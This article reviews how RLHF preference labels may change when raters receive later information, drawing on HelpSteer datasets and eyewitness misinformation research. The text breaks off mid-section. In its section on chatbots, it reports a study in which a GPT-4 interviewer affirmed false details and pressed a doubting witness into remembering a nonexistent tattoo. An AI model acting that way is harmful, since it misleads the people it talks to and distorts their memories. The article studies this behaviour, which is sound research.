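# How human preference labels change when raters receive later information

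## How preference labels are collected and where later information enters

A preference label is a person's recorded judgment that one output of an AI model is better than another. AI developers buy these labels in large numbers and train their models on them. Raters, also called annotators, usually read a prompt and two outputs, pick the better output and move on to the next item. They sometimes receive more information later, such as a model's argument for one of the outputs, a colleague's opposite verdict, a possibly inaccurate record of their earlier choice, or the results of using the output in practice. They may then change the label, perhaps forgetting that they once thought otherwise, or they may keep it and become more confident in it. Psychologists have long studied such changes in eyewitnesses. Research on raters is recent, and few studies record a label, show the rater something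 new and then ask again.

### From a choice to a reward model

Developers use these labels in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that scores an output for a given prompt. Finally, the language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

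Developers collect preference labels from people because many tasks have no answer that a program can check. A program can check a sum, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that no simple check covers the plot or pace of a story. AI models now produce much of the preference data that human raters once supplied. Academic studies find that the two kinds of data perform comparably, according to Lambert, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

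Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons from which, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), the practice of collecting pairwise preferences derives. It turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the reward model gives output A a score of 2 and output B a score of 1. The gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

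Developers train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all the labels. The penalty for this pair is about 0.31 if the rater recorded A and about 1.31 if the rater recorded B, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. The formula has no term for when the rater made the choice or what the rater had read by then.

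### One label, step by step

Few developers describe their labelling in detail. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis showing that makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. NVIDIA's public HelpSteer datasets are an exception, particularly the one released in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025).

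A rater on that project read a prompt and two responses, then scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The rater next chose one of seven preference labels. Six ranged from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better), with −1 and +1 meaning slightly better, and the seventh was for marking both responses invalid. There was no option for a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted raters to look harder at small differences. The rater also wrote a justification, which averaged about 100 words. In the guidelines, the researchers asked raters to put instruction following first and correctness second, to search the internet when unsure of a fact, and to prefer the shorter response when all else was equal.

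Three to five raters labelled each pair independently. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their mean. They excluded from training the 22% of pairs whose rounded mean was 0. One rater's change of mind can therefore remove a pair from training. If three raters all record −1, the pair enters training as a slight preference for response 1. If one of them moves to +1, the neighbouring option, the mean becomes −0.33, which rounds to 0, and the pair is excluded.

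The strength of a preference can also affect training. Wang and colleagues tried a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that multiplies each pair's penalty by the recorded strength, from 1 to 3. The reward model trained with it scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, compared with 91.5 for the ordinary loss. Under the modified loss, changing a label from "slightly better" to "much better" triples the pair's weight, even though the preferred response stays the same.

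After the raters finished, the vendor checked their work. For the scores in the parent dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports at least two human reviews of every annotation, plus automated checks. When the first three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, the vendor brought in two new raters. The team and the vendor discarded about half of all annotations.

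Wang and colleagues describe the preference choice and its written justification together, but neither their account of data collection nor their ranking guidelines specify which came first. They also do not state whether raters could change their choice after writing the justification. Both details matter for studying later information. A justification written first was part of forming the judgment, whereas a rater who chose first was defending a judgment already on record and might have wanted to switch if the defence was hard to write.

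The verdict appears only in the first sentence of 57.6% of the justifications and only in the last sentence of 7.3%, but sentence order is poor evidence of the order in which raters clicked. Some raters wrote that the two responses were equal, which the scale did not let them record, so a label can misstate a rater's view even before the rater sees anyone else's opinion.

The guidelines for the successor dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, are fuller. Wang and colleagues list the steps as flagging invalid tasks, rating, ranking, and then justifying. The ranking must agree with the helpfulness scores, so "much better" requires a difference of at least two points. A rater who notices a conflict while ranking has to change the scores or the ranking, and the guidelines don't provide for keeping the earlier version. The parent dataset also lacks earlier versions. Xu and colleagues note that NVIDIA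 has since released its individual annotations, which show how raters differ from one another, but showing how one rater changed would require successive versions of that rater's label.

The raw HelpSteer2-Preference labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.489, on a scale that measures agreement beyond chance and where 1 is perfect. Kappa rose to 0.878 only after Wang and colleagues removed outliers and near-ties. The higher figure describes agreement among the labels left after filtering, and it doesn't show whether any rater would give the same label twice.

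### Where later information can reach the rater

Once a rater has recorded a first label, new material can arrive by several routes. Most of them are ordinary parts of quality control.

| Later information | How it can reach the rater | Position in the HelpSteer projects |
|---|---|---|
| A model's critique or justification | The interface displays it after the first label, or the rater asks a chatbot | HelpSteer3-Preference bars raters from using AI tools |
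| A reviewer's or co-rater's label | A reviewer returns the item, or an adjudicator asks raters to settle a disagreement | Raters label independently; HelpSteer2 adds new raters when the first three disagree |
| A record of the rater's own choice | The screen shows the choice while the rater justifies, checks or re-rates it | No description of what the screen showed |
| An outcome | Someone runs the code, tries the advice or checks the prediction | Raters may search the web while judging; no reports of outcomes |

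The second route, in which raters learn other people's opinions, is the hardest to rule out from published descriptions. Wang and colleagues count the reviews of each HelpSteer2 annotation but do not report whether reviewers sent items back to raters or whether raters saw the reviewers' opinions. Bringing in new raters avoids the problem because nobody has to reconsider an earlier label. If the original raters confer instead, their revised labels mix their colleagues' views with their own.

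The ban on AI tools closes the first route for one project, but developers have reasons to use it elsewhere. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that people will struggle to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and they plan to use AI to help with the oversight. One obvious form of that help is showing raters a model's critique.

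Later information can also reach raters gradually, over the weeks of a project. Lambert explains that vendors deliver preference data in weekly batches and that buyers use the first weeks for calibration. During the HelpSteer2 project, Wang and colleagues and their vendor kept clarifying how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, partly because of those clarifications and partly because the vendor removed unreliable raters. A clarification made in the third week also applies to items labelled in the first, but those labels change only if someone sends the items back. A rater's standards may also shift without new instructions, and Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on a rater's own preferences as an open question.

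### Information alongside the judgment and information after it

Concurrent information is on the screen while the rater makes the first judgment, and later information arrives after that judgment is recorded. The same critique can be either, but most experiments with raters test only the concurrent case.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the concurrent case, in which raters receive information while they choose. Participants compared short drives by a vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching a goal. While choosing, some participants saw each drive's total reward, and some saw its regret, meaning how far the driving fell short of the best possible decisions. The two figures can favour different drives, and participants' choices closely followed whichever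 one they were shown.

That is good evidence that a display shapes a preference as people form it, and it fits the view of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues that labels resemble survey answers more than readings of a fixed inner preference. It does not show whether people who had already chosen would switch after seeing the numbers, since they might stick to a choice they had committed to. A concurrent design also collects no label before the information appears. Researchers can estimate the average effect by comparing a group that saw the information with a group that did not, but they cannot tell which individuals would have chosen differently without it.

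### What changes, and how to name the change

Later information can change the label, the rater's stated confidence in it, and the rater's memory of the first judgment. An example from the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines helps distinguish these effects. A user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. Response 1 correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while response 2 gets both details right but names England. Wang and colleagues tell raters to prefer response 1 because the user asked who won.

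Later information can change a rater's label, confidence, or memory of an earlier choice. The label changes if a rater first prefers response 2 because it gives the correct date and city, then reads a match report and switches to response 1. Only the confidence changes if a second rater, who chose response 1 from the start, hears that a colleague agrees and moves from "somewhat confident" to "very confident" on a three-point scale like the one Wang and colleagues used for judgments of correctness in HelpSteer2. The memory changes if, a week later, the first rater sincerely reports having preferred response 1 all along. This resembles the misinformation effect, in which witnesses report misleading details they learned after an event as part of the event itself. The HelpSteer procedures include no step at which raters recall an earlier choice, so the data would not show a change in memory.

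Drift is any change over time in a rater's labels for the same item. It can result from fatigue, a new guideline, or chance if the rater was nearly indifferent. A legitimate update is a change caused by information that is relevant to what the label is meant to measure and that the rater weighs appropriately. The switch after reading the match report is a legitimate update because the label is meant to reflect correctness. Contamination is a change caused by irrelevant later information, or by relevant information that the rater trusts too much. If the rater had switched after learning only that response 1 came from a famous company's model, that would be contamination, even though the new label is correct. Whether a change is legitimate depends on the reason for it as well as the final label, and distinguishing legitimate updates from contamination in practice requires a separate test.

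Researchers who study advice measure the size of a change with the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a rater scores an output 4 out of 10, learns that a colleague gave it 8, and revises the score to 5.2. The rater has moved 1.2 points across the 4-point gap between the two original scores, so the colleague's advice has a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the rater ignored the advice, 1 means the rater adopted it, and a negative weight means the rater moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first answer, so it cannot capture a colleague's agreement or any confidence that agreement adds. It also requires a first answer, so it does not apply to purely concurrent designs.

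Preference labels don't suit this measure well. When a rater can only pick A or B, the weight after contrary advice is either 0 or 1. The seven-option scale allows values in between, but the same weight can reverse one rater's preference and not another's. A rater who starts at −3, hears +1 and settles on −1 has a weight of 0.5 and still prefers response 1. A rater who starts at −1, hears +3 and settles on +1 also has a weight of 0.5, but now prefers response 2.

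## What misleading information does to the memory of an event

A rater who misremembers an earlier choice resembles a witness who misremembers an accident, and psychologists have studied such witnesses for half a century. In most of their experiments, participants first watch an event, usually in a film or a series of slides. They then receive information about it, some of it false, in a question, a written account or a conversation. Finally, they take a memory test on what they saw. Researchers measure the misinformation effect by how much worse these participants do than a control group that goes through the same steps without the false detail.

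Participants always receive the false information after the event, and they are asked to report what they remember, which has a right answer, unlike a preference. They usually give no answer about the critical detail before receiving it, so these experiments, like the concurrent ones with raters, show average effects but rarely show whether a particular person's answer changed.

### Smashed cars and a yield sign

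Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked after each one how fast the cars had been going. The question had five versions that differed only in the verb. Students who read that the cars "hit" each other estimated 34.0 mph on average, and those who read "smashed" estimated 40.8 mph. The actual speed made much less difference. The average estimate was 37.7 mph for a staged crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one at 40 mph.

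A student wavering between 30 and 40 mph might choose the higher estimate because of the verb, without any change in memory. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment about a detail that nobody had mentioned. They showed 150 students a film of a multiple-car accident, then asked a third of them the "smashed" question, a third the "hit" question and a third nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. In the "smashed" group 32% reported seeing some, compared with 14% in the "hit" group and 12% in the group with no speed question. Students who had given higher speed estimates were more likely to report glass, but among students with similar estimates, the "smashed" group still reported it more often, by about 12 percentage points on average.

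Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, planted a specific false detail in a question. Their 195 students watched slides in which a red Datsun stopped at a junction, turned and knocked down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign or, in another version, at the yield sign. This question named the wrong sign for about half the students. After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, they chose between a slide with a stop sign and a slide with a yield sign. Of those who had read about the correct sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those who had read about the wrong one.

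That gap overstates the effect of the false detail, because the comparison group had been reminded of the correct sign. A follow-up with 90 students added a version of the question that mentioned only an intersection. Of the students who read about the correct sign, 70% answered correctly, compared with 63% of those who read about no sign and 43% of those who read about the wrong one. The false detail therefore lowered accuracy by about 20 points relative to no sign. The basic finding has held up. *The history of an idea*, a review of the field by Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), describes a 2025 replication by Wiechert and colleagues that used a new video of a car crash and again found that misled participants did worse.

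### Four accounts of the error

A witness may see a stop sign, read about a yield sign and then report a yield sign. According to the alteration account, the witness stored the stop sign, and the new detail then overwrote it or merged with it. Loftus and Palmer proposed a version of this account in which what people see and what they later hear can fuse into a single memory.

According to the retrieval account, both signs are still in memory. The yield sign comes to mind more easily and blocks recall of the stop sign, though a good enough cue might help the person remember the stop sign.

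On the source-confusion account, the witness remembers the yield sign but not where it came from, and mistakes a detail from the questionnaire for one from the slides. *Misinformation effect* (Pickrell, Bernstein and Loftus) describes a model of this kind by Ayers and Reder. Reading about a yield sign leaves the idea highly active in the witness's mind. The witness notices that it comes to mind easily, doesn't know why, and may conclude that they saw it.

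The acceptance account explains how misleading information can change what a witness reports without damaging memory. The witness may never have taken in the original sign, or may have forgotten it before reading the question, and so reports the only sign they know of, the one in the question. Or the witness may remember both signs but assume that the researcher is right.

The accounts differ over whether an interviewer could ever recover the memory of the stop sign. Under the retrieval and source-confusion accounts, the right question might recover it. Under the alteration account the memory no longer exists, and under the acceptance account it often never formed.

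Loftus, Miller and Burns had some evidence against the simplest forms of acceptance. In their follow-up, they told students after the test that the question might have named the wrong sign, and asked which sign they had seen and which they had read about. Of the misled students who had chosen wrongly, only 12% said that they had seen one sign and read about the other, so few seem to have knowingly gone along with the question. In another experiment, 90 students filled in a diagram of the scene straight after the slides. About 45% added the correct sign, and more than half did so when the diagram already showed a car near the junction. Many students had therefore stored the sign, but many others may not have.

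### Taking the wrong answer off the test

Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that the standard test could not settle the question, because misled people can score worse even if nobody's memory has been harmed. Suppose 100 witnesses see a can of Coke on a desk and 40 of them remember it. Asked to choose between Coke and 7-Up, the other 60 guess, and half of them guess correctly, so 70 witnesses choose Coke. Now suppose that all 100 first read an account that mentions a can of 7-Up, and that 40 of the 60 who don't remember the Coke remember the 7-Up from the account. Those 40 choose 7-Up, the remaining 20 guess, and only 50 witnesses choose Coke. The score drops by 20 points, although the same 40 people still remember the Coke.

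McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test replaced the misleading item with a new one, so participants might choose between Coke and Sunkist. In the example above, 70 witnesses would now choose Coke whether or not they had read about the 7-Up. If the account had damaged the memory of the Coke, misled witnesses would pick Sunkist more often than controls. Pickrell and colleagues report that, across six experiments, misled participants were right 37% of the time on the standard test, compared with 72% for controls. On the modified test, misled participants were right 72% of the time and controls 75%. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that misleading information neither erases the original memory nor makes it inaccessible.

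The misled group's 37% is lower than gap-filling alone would produce. If controls who don't remember the original guess evenly, a score of 72% implies that 44% of all controls remember it. A misled group with the same memories could score below 44% only if some people who remembered the original chose the other item. McCloskey and Zaragoza's account allows for this because it includes participants who remember both items and trust the experimenter's memory over their own.

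Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) replied in *The Fate of Memory* that the modified test was not sensitive enough to detect small losses, because with only two options, half of the people who remember nothing still answer correctly by guessing. They cited an undergraduate thesis by Benzing, who asked participants to spread probability points over four options, so that someone fairly sure of a hammer might put 70 points on it and 10 on each of three other tools. Misled participants did worse on this test even when the suggested item was not among the options, though the effect was much smaller than on the standard test. One thesis is weak evidence, but its result would mean that a substantial part of the usual effect comes from people accepting the suggestion and some comes from impaired memory.

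Loftus and colleagues also argued that a test offering only two distinct objects cannot detect a memory that blends the original with the later information. In experiments from 1977, people who saw a green car and later read that it was blue tended to pick a blue or a bluish green from a colour chart. Those who picked bluish green seem to have kept something of the original colour. McCloskey and Zaragoza could answer that these people remembered both colours and deliberately chose one in between. Against this, Loftus and colleagues could offer only how firmly people held to their blended answers.

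Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, used McCloskey and Zaragoza's slides in a more revealing test. They asked 72 students about each item (Coke, 7-Up and Sunkist) separately. Students recognised the item they had seen 65% of the time when the written account named no brand, but only 43% of the time when it named a different one. They correctly rejected the new item 76% of the time in both cases. That would explain why the modified test had shown so little effect. A student who no longer knows whether there was a Coke can still choose Coke over Sunkist by knowing that there was no Sunkist.

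Students who were misled about an item said yes to both the original and the suggested version 19% of the time, so some of them remembered both. Others may have remembered only the 7-Up and denied the Coke because they assumed there was a single can. Tversky and Tuchin doubted that this explained the whole drop, since the office in the slides was cluttered enough to hold two. In another experiment, misled participants were as accurate as the controls on the modified test but took longer to answer, which also suggests interference.

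Pickrell and colleagues describe a consensus that no single process produces every result. Wiechert and colleagues similarly concluded from their replication that the wish to give the expected answer may play some part, alongside a substantial effect on memory. Acceptance probably explains much of the drop on the standard test, and interference or source confusion probably explains much of the rest. Nobody has shown that a memory was erased, and it would be hard to show because a better cue might always bring the memory back.

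### Why people fail to notice

People are more likely to adopt a false detail if they don't immediately notice that it conflicts with what they remember. Tousignant and colleagues proposed this in 1986 as the discrepancy detection principle. People seem to notice such conflicts rarely. When Tversky and Tuchin questioned their students closely afterwards, only three claimed to have noticed a discrepancy, and only one of those had noticed a real conflict between the slides and the written account.

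The principle explains why suggestions work better when they are easy to overlook. *Qualities of the Unreal* (1986) cites earlier findings that people adopt false details more often when the details are minor or appear in a parenthetical clause. The question about the Datsun had both features, since it was about a passing car and only presupposed the sign.

Delay should have a similar effect, because a faded memory conflicts less with the false detail. Loftus, Miller and Burns tested this with 648 students, most of whom took the memory test between 20 minutes and a week after the slides. On the test, 46% of students chose the right sign if the misleading question had come straight after the slides, compared with 31.5% if it had come just before the test. The researchers acknowledged that they did not vary the time before the question separately from the time after it. Delaying the question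 also brought it closer to the test, so the false detail was fresher in students' minds. They also noted that Dooling and Christiaansen, using a text about a famous person, had found that early misinformation distorted memory more. They could not explain the difference. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues nonetheless treat the effect of delay as established, and cite a later study in support.

Evidence is mixed on whether people with better memories resist misinformation better, as they should if noticing a conflict is what protects people. Chinese students who scored higher on intelligence tests were more resistant, and young children and older adults are more susceptible than young adults. But people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall their own past in unusual detail, accepted false details as often as anyone else. According to Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, susceptibility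 on one kind of false-memory task also does not predict susceptibility on another well, so it would be hard to recruit people who reliably resist.

Repetition strengthens the effect too. In a 1996 experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza, participants watched a film of a burglary and then encountered a false detail either once or three times during questioning. Those who encountered it three times were more likely to adopt it, especially if it came in different forms, such as speech and writing. Discrepancy detection doesn't obviously predict this, since three mentions give a witness three chances to notice the discrepancy. Source confusion explains it better, because each mention makes the detail more familiar and its origin harder to place.

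A source's credibility matters most when the witness notices the conflict and has to decide whom to believe. Many experiments use a credible source without testing whether its credibility makes a difference. In one, Loftus, Miller and Burns attributed a misleading description to someone who had supposedly studied the slides for much longer. Correct choices fell from 71% to 55%, but the experiment did not include a less credible author for comparison.

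More direct evidence comes from Wulff, Karanian and colleagues (2025), in *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*. Their 122 participants watched a 22-minute burglary scene from a French film and returned a day later. Some then took a memory test while the rest played a computer game. Next, everyone listened to a narrative of the burglary with some false details. The researchers then warned half of them that the narrative's source was uncertain and its accuracy unverified, and everyone took a final test. Among people who had taken the earlier test, the warning raised accuracy on the misdescribed details from 23% to 36%. It made no significant difference among those who had played the game.

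### Accurate details and the effect of an earlier test

The narrative in that experiment described eight of the 24 critical details accurately and eight inaccurately. It left the other eight vague, for example by mentioning that the burglars blocked the window but not that they used a blanket. On the final test, participants were right about 63% of the accurately described details, 45% of the vague ones and 35% of the misdescribed ones. Loftus, Miller and Burns had also found that reading about the correct traffic sign helped. Later information can therefore make a report more or less accurate. But a more accurate report doesn't necessarily mean a better memory, since someone who never noticed the blanket can repeat the word from the narrative.

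The earlier test made both effects stronger. Participants who had taken it got 73% of the accurately described details right, against 53% for those who had not. On the misdescribed details, they got 30% right, against 40%. The two groups did not differ on the vague details. Psychologists call this increased vulnerability to misinformation "retrieval-enhanced suggestibility". Among people who had not taken the earlier test, the misinformation effect was too small to be statistically significant, with 40% correct on misdescribed details and 44% on vague ones.

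The two main explanations are that recalling a detail makes the memory of it temporarily easier to change, and that the test teaches people which details matter, so they pay more attention when the narrative reaches them. An earlier study by Gordon and Thomas supports the second explanation. It found that people who had taken a test spent longer reading the relevant parts of a narrative. The gain from casting doubt on the source also supports it, because participants could hardly have recovered the original details if the narrative had replaced them.

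Other results suggest that an early test is harmless or even helpful. Rindal and colleagues followed a similar procedure but offered a final choice between the original detail and an unrelated one, as in McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test, and found no increase in suggestibility. Loftus, Miller and Burns found that students who answered questions that didn't mention the sign straight after the slides later remembered it somewhat better than students who answered the same questions just before the test. The advantage was about 15 points after 20 minutes and after a day. They suspected that the early questions had led students to mentally review the scene. But the difference was not significant across all the intervals, and these students were never given false information about the sign.

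The form of the final test seems to explain the conflict better than the timing of the first test does. People who have taken a first test seem to learn the false detail better, and this does most harm when the final test lets them report it. Wulff and colleagues waited a day before the first test, partly because they expected a test to strengthen the memory less by then. But they cite earlier experiments that found greater suggestibility even when the whole procedure took two hours.

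Recording a preference label resembles taking such a test, because the rater commits to an answer before the later information arrives. If the parallel holds, recording the label may do little to protect the rater's own memory of the judgment, although the database keeps the first label unless someone overwrites it. Recording may even make the rater pay more attention to later claims from a reviewer or a model about the same point.

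### AI chatbots and altered images

In the older experiments, researchers wrote the false details in advance and gave every misled participant the same ones, but a chatbot can fit its replies to what the witness has just said. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people, who watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. A quarter had no interview. Another quarter filled in a survey of 25 questions, five of which contained false details. One of these asked about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The other half answered the same questions from a chatbot, which either followed a fixed script or used GPT-4 to comment on their answers. All participants then answered questions about what they had seen, and again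 a week later.

| Interview | False answers to the five critical questions, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of answers, not of people. The GPT-4 chatbot produced significantly more false answers on the first day than any other condition, and its feedback seems to have caused the increase. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so Loftus, Sutton and colleagues are slightly too broad when they summarise the experiment as showing that AI chatbots produce more false memories than conventional interviewing. Within a week, the gap between the GPT-4 group and the group with no interview narrowed from about 26 points to 16, because false answers nearly doubled in the group with no interview. Those participants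 had by then seen the false details in the first round of test questions.

Chan and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to tell witnesses that an answer matched the evidence if it was correct or if, on the five misleading questions, it agreed with the false detail. If an answer contradicted the facts, GPT-4 was to say that it did not match. In practice, it also pushed back when a witness rightly doubted a false detail. When one participant was unsure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not agree with its records and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one. The researchers compare such feedback to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. The comparison fits the cases in which the chatbot praised a mistaken answer, but contradicting a doubtful witness is closer to pressure from an authority. No human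 interviewer gave the same feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether a chatbot misleads people more than a person with the same instructions would.

Altered images can mislead without any conversation. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. They then saw the set again in one of four versions: unchanged, with AI edits to 12 of the photographs, as short AI-generated videos of the originals, or as videos of the edited set. The edits changed details such as a person's expression or the presence of a military vehicle. When asked about the original photographs, participants who had seen them unchanged both times gave false answers 18.9% of the time. The figure was 23.7% for videos of the originals, 31.4% for edited photographs and 38.7% for videos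 of the edited set. The difference between the last two was not significant, so it is uncertain whether animating an edited image makes it more misleading.

The participants knew the second set had been through a filter, and a label marked the images as enhanced. They had also seen the originals only minutes before. But nobody told them which details had changed, and the general label did not prevent the errors.

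## How rating an output differs from recalling an event

Participants in the experiments on chatbots and altered images had to report what a video or a set of photographs had shown, and nothing they learned afterwards could change the right answer. A rater who compares two outputs, however, can usually read them again, and something the rater has learned since the first rating may be a good reason to answer differently.

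### Three questions for the same rater

Suppose a user asks an AI model to double a pancake recipe that calls for two eggs. Response 1 gives the new quantities and clear cooking steps, while response 2 gives only the quantities. A rater picks response 1 and reports being "fairly sure". The next day the rater sees the pair again, with a model's argument that response 2 is better because response 1 failed to double the eggs. In one version of this example, the argument is sound because response 1 lists two eggs and response 2 lists four. In the other, both responses list four eggs, so the argument is wrong.

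A researcher could now ask "Which is better?", "Which did you choose?" and "How sure were you?"

A rater asked "Which is better?" has to make a fresh judgment. If accuracy matters more than presentation, response 2 is better when the justification is sound, and response 1 is better when it is false. The rater can check the justification by counting the eggs, whereas the students who watched the red Datsun could not go back to the junction and look at the sign.

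To answer "Which did you choose?" and "How sure were you?", the rater has to remember. The right answers are "response 1" and "fairly sure", regardless of how many eggs the recipe lists. A sound justification can therefore improve the label and still leave the rater falsely remembering that they preferred response 2 all along. The eyewitness research is relevant mainly to the rater's memory.

Asking raters how sure they are now is different from asking how sure they were yesterday. A rater who has just checked the output has good reason to be surer than before, but that is no reason to report having been very sure yesterday. People who learn how something turned out often overestimate how well they had foreseen it, an error called hindsight bias.

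In practice, rating and recalling are harder to separate. If the researcher does not show the outputs again, the rater has to judge them from memory, and a false claim about eggs can then affect the rating much as a false claim about a yield sign affects recall. Raters may also repeat a choice they remember just to be consistent, or guess a choice they have forgotten from what they prefer now.

### When a changed label is an error

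A memory report is wrong if it doesn't match the past. A changed preference label may correct a mistake, as when response 1 really lists two eggs, or introduce one, as when the justification is false. Sometimes neither label is a mistake, because a rater may prefer the sadder of two good poems on Monday and the funnier one on Thursday without any fact about the poems making either choice wrong.

Whether an outside influence has spoiled a label also depends on why the developer wanted it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under extension, raters try to answer as the system's designers would, so the designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. Under evidence, a label gives the designers a reason to believe something about a fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, or about a community's views, such as whether a word is offensive.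 Under authority, the raters' decision binds the designers to some degree because of who the raters are. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have such authority, but a random or representative group might if the designers had agreed to be bound.

Discussing hard cases with raters can suit one project and undermine another, depending on the role the raters' judgments play. When OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, its researchers answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so the chat room fitted the purpose. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as a request for evidence. The researchers also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne argues that this diluted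 the raters' judgments with the researchers' own, though it may have been necessary in practice.

The roles also lead to different verdicts on a rater who changes a label. The table compares these verdicts for three messages a rater might receive after choosing a response.

| Purpose of the label | "The designers prefer the other response" | "Your choice contains a factual error" | "Most users prefer the other response" |
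|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Good reason to change | Good reason if the designers care about accuracy here | Poor reason, unless the designers want to follow users |
| Evidence about a fact | Poor reason, unless the designers know the subject better | Good reason | Weak reason at most |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | Poor reason | Good reason if the community would care | Depends on why the developer chose the rater |
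| Exercise authority | Poor reason | Good reason | Poor reason if the rater merely defers |

The entry that depends on the choice of rater is based on Coyne's distinction between two kinds of rater. Some raters are good judges of what a community thinks, and they should use a reliable poll if they see one. Others contribute only as members of a representative sample. If these raters change their labels to match the poll, the developer counts the majority's opinion twice and loses the minority's.

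A real error about eggs is a good reason to change the label under almost any role a rater might have, but for tone the role matters. Coyne would let designers decide whether a model should sound excited or neutral, so their note about tone would be legitimate guidance. Coyne would give the public authority over whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy, so a note from designers about that would contaminate the labels.

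A single preference label often covers accuracy, tone and politics together. Coyne recommends collecting judgments on each separately, with different raters and instructions where necessary. OpenAI instead asked its raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves them unsure whose standard to apply. If raters do not know what a label is for, researchers will struggle to tell whether a later message distorted it. Coyne's argument rests on developers' written accounts of their projects, which do not show how raters understood the job, so Coyne suggests interviewing the raters.

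### Preferences that people form while answering

The three roles all assume that the rater has a judgment to give. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) discussed experiments in which people ranked the same options differently depending on how researchers asked. For instance, they might choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale. Slovic described an emerging view that people often construct a preference while answering, and asked in what sense a preference exists if equivalent questions produce opposite rankings.

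On this view, a rater who changes a label may have formed a preference twice, from different material each time, rather than abandoned a settled opinion. For example, the rater might notice a recipe's clear cooking steps one day and its missing eggs the next. A later justification can supply some of this material without adding new facts, by drawing attention to a feature the rater had overlooked.

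In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. The annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two responses or marked no preference. An annotator's scores matched their own direct choice only 60% of the time. Two different annotators making direct choices agreed 59% of the time, but after correction for chance, annotators agreed with themselves somewhat better (a kappa of 0.50) than with each other (0.40).

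Most of the mismatches were mild, involving a tie in one of the formats. In the rest, about 12% of all comparisons, the annotator's preference reversed between formats. Some of the difference may also be ordinary drift, because the two formats came at different times. Rewording the question can also change people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reworded their question about pairs of drives and moved choices towards the criterion they were aiming for, though only for some criteria and settings.

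### One greeting with three scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference depends on what the rater happened to notice. A measurement artefact comes from confusion or inattention. A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, even if these are not yet firm.

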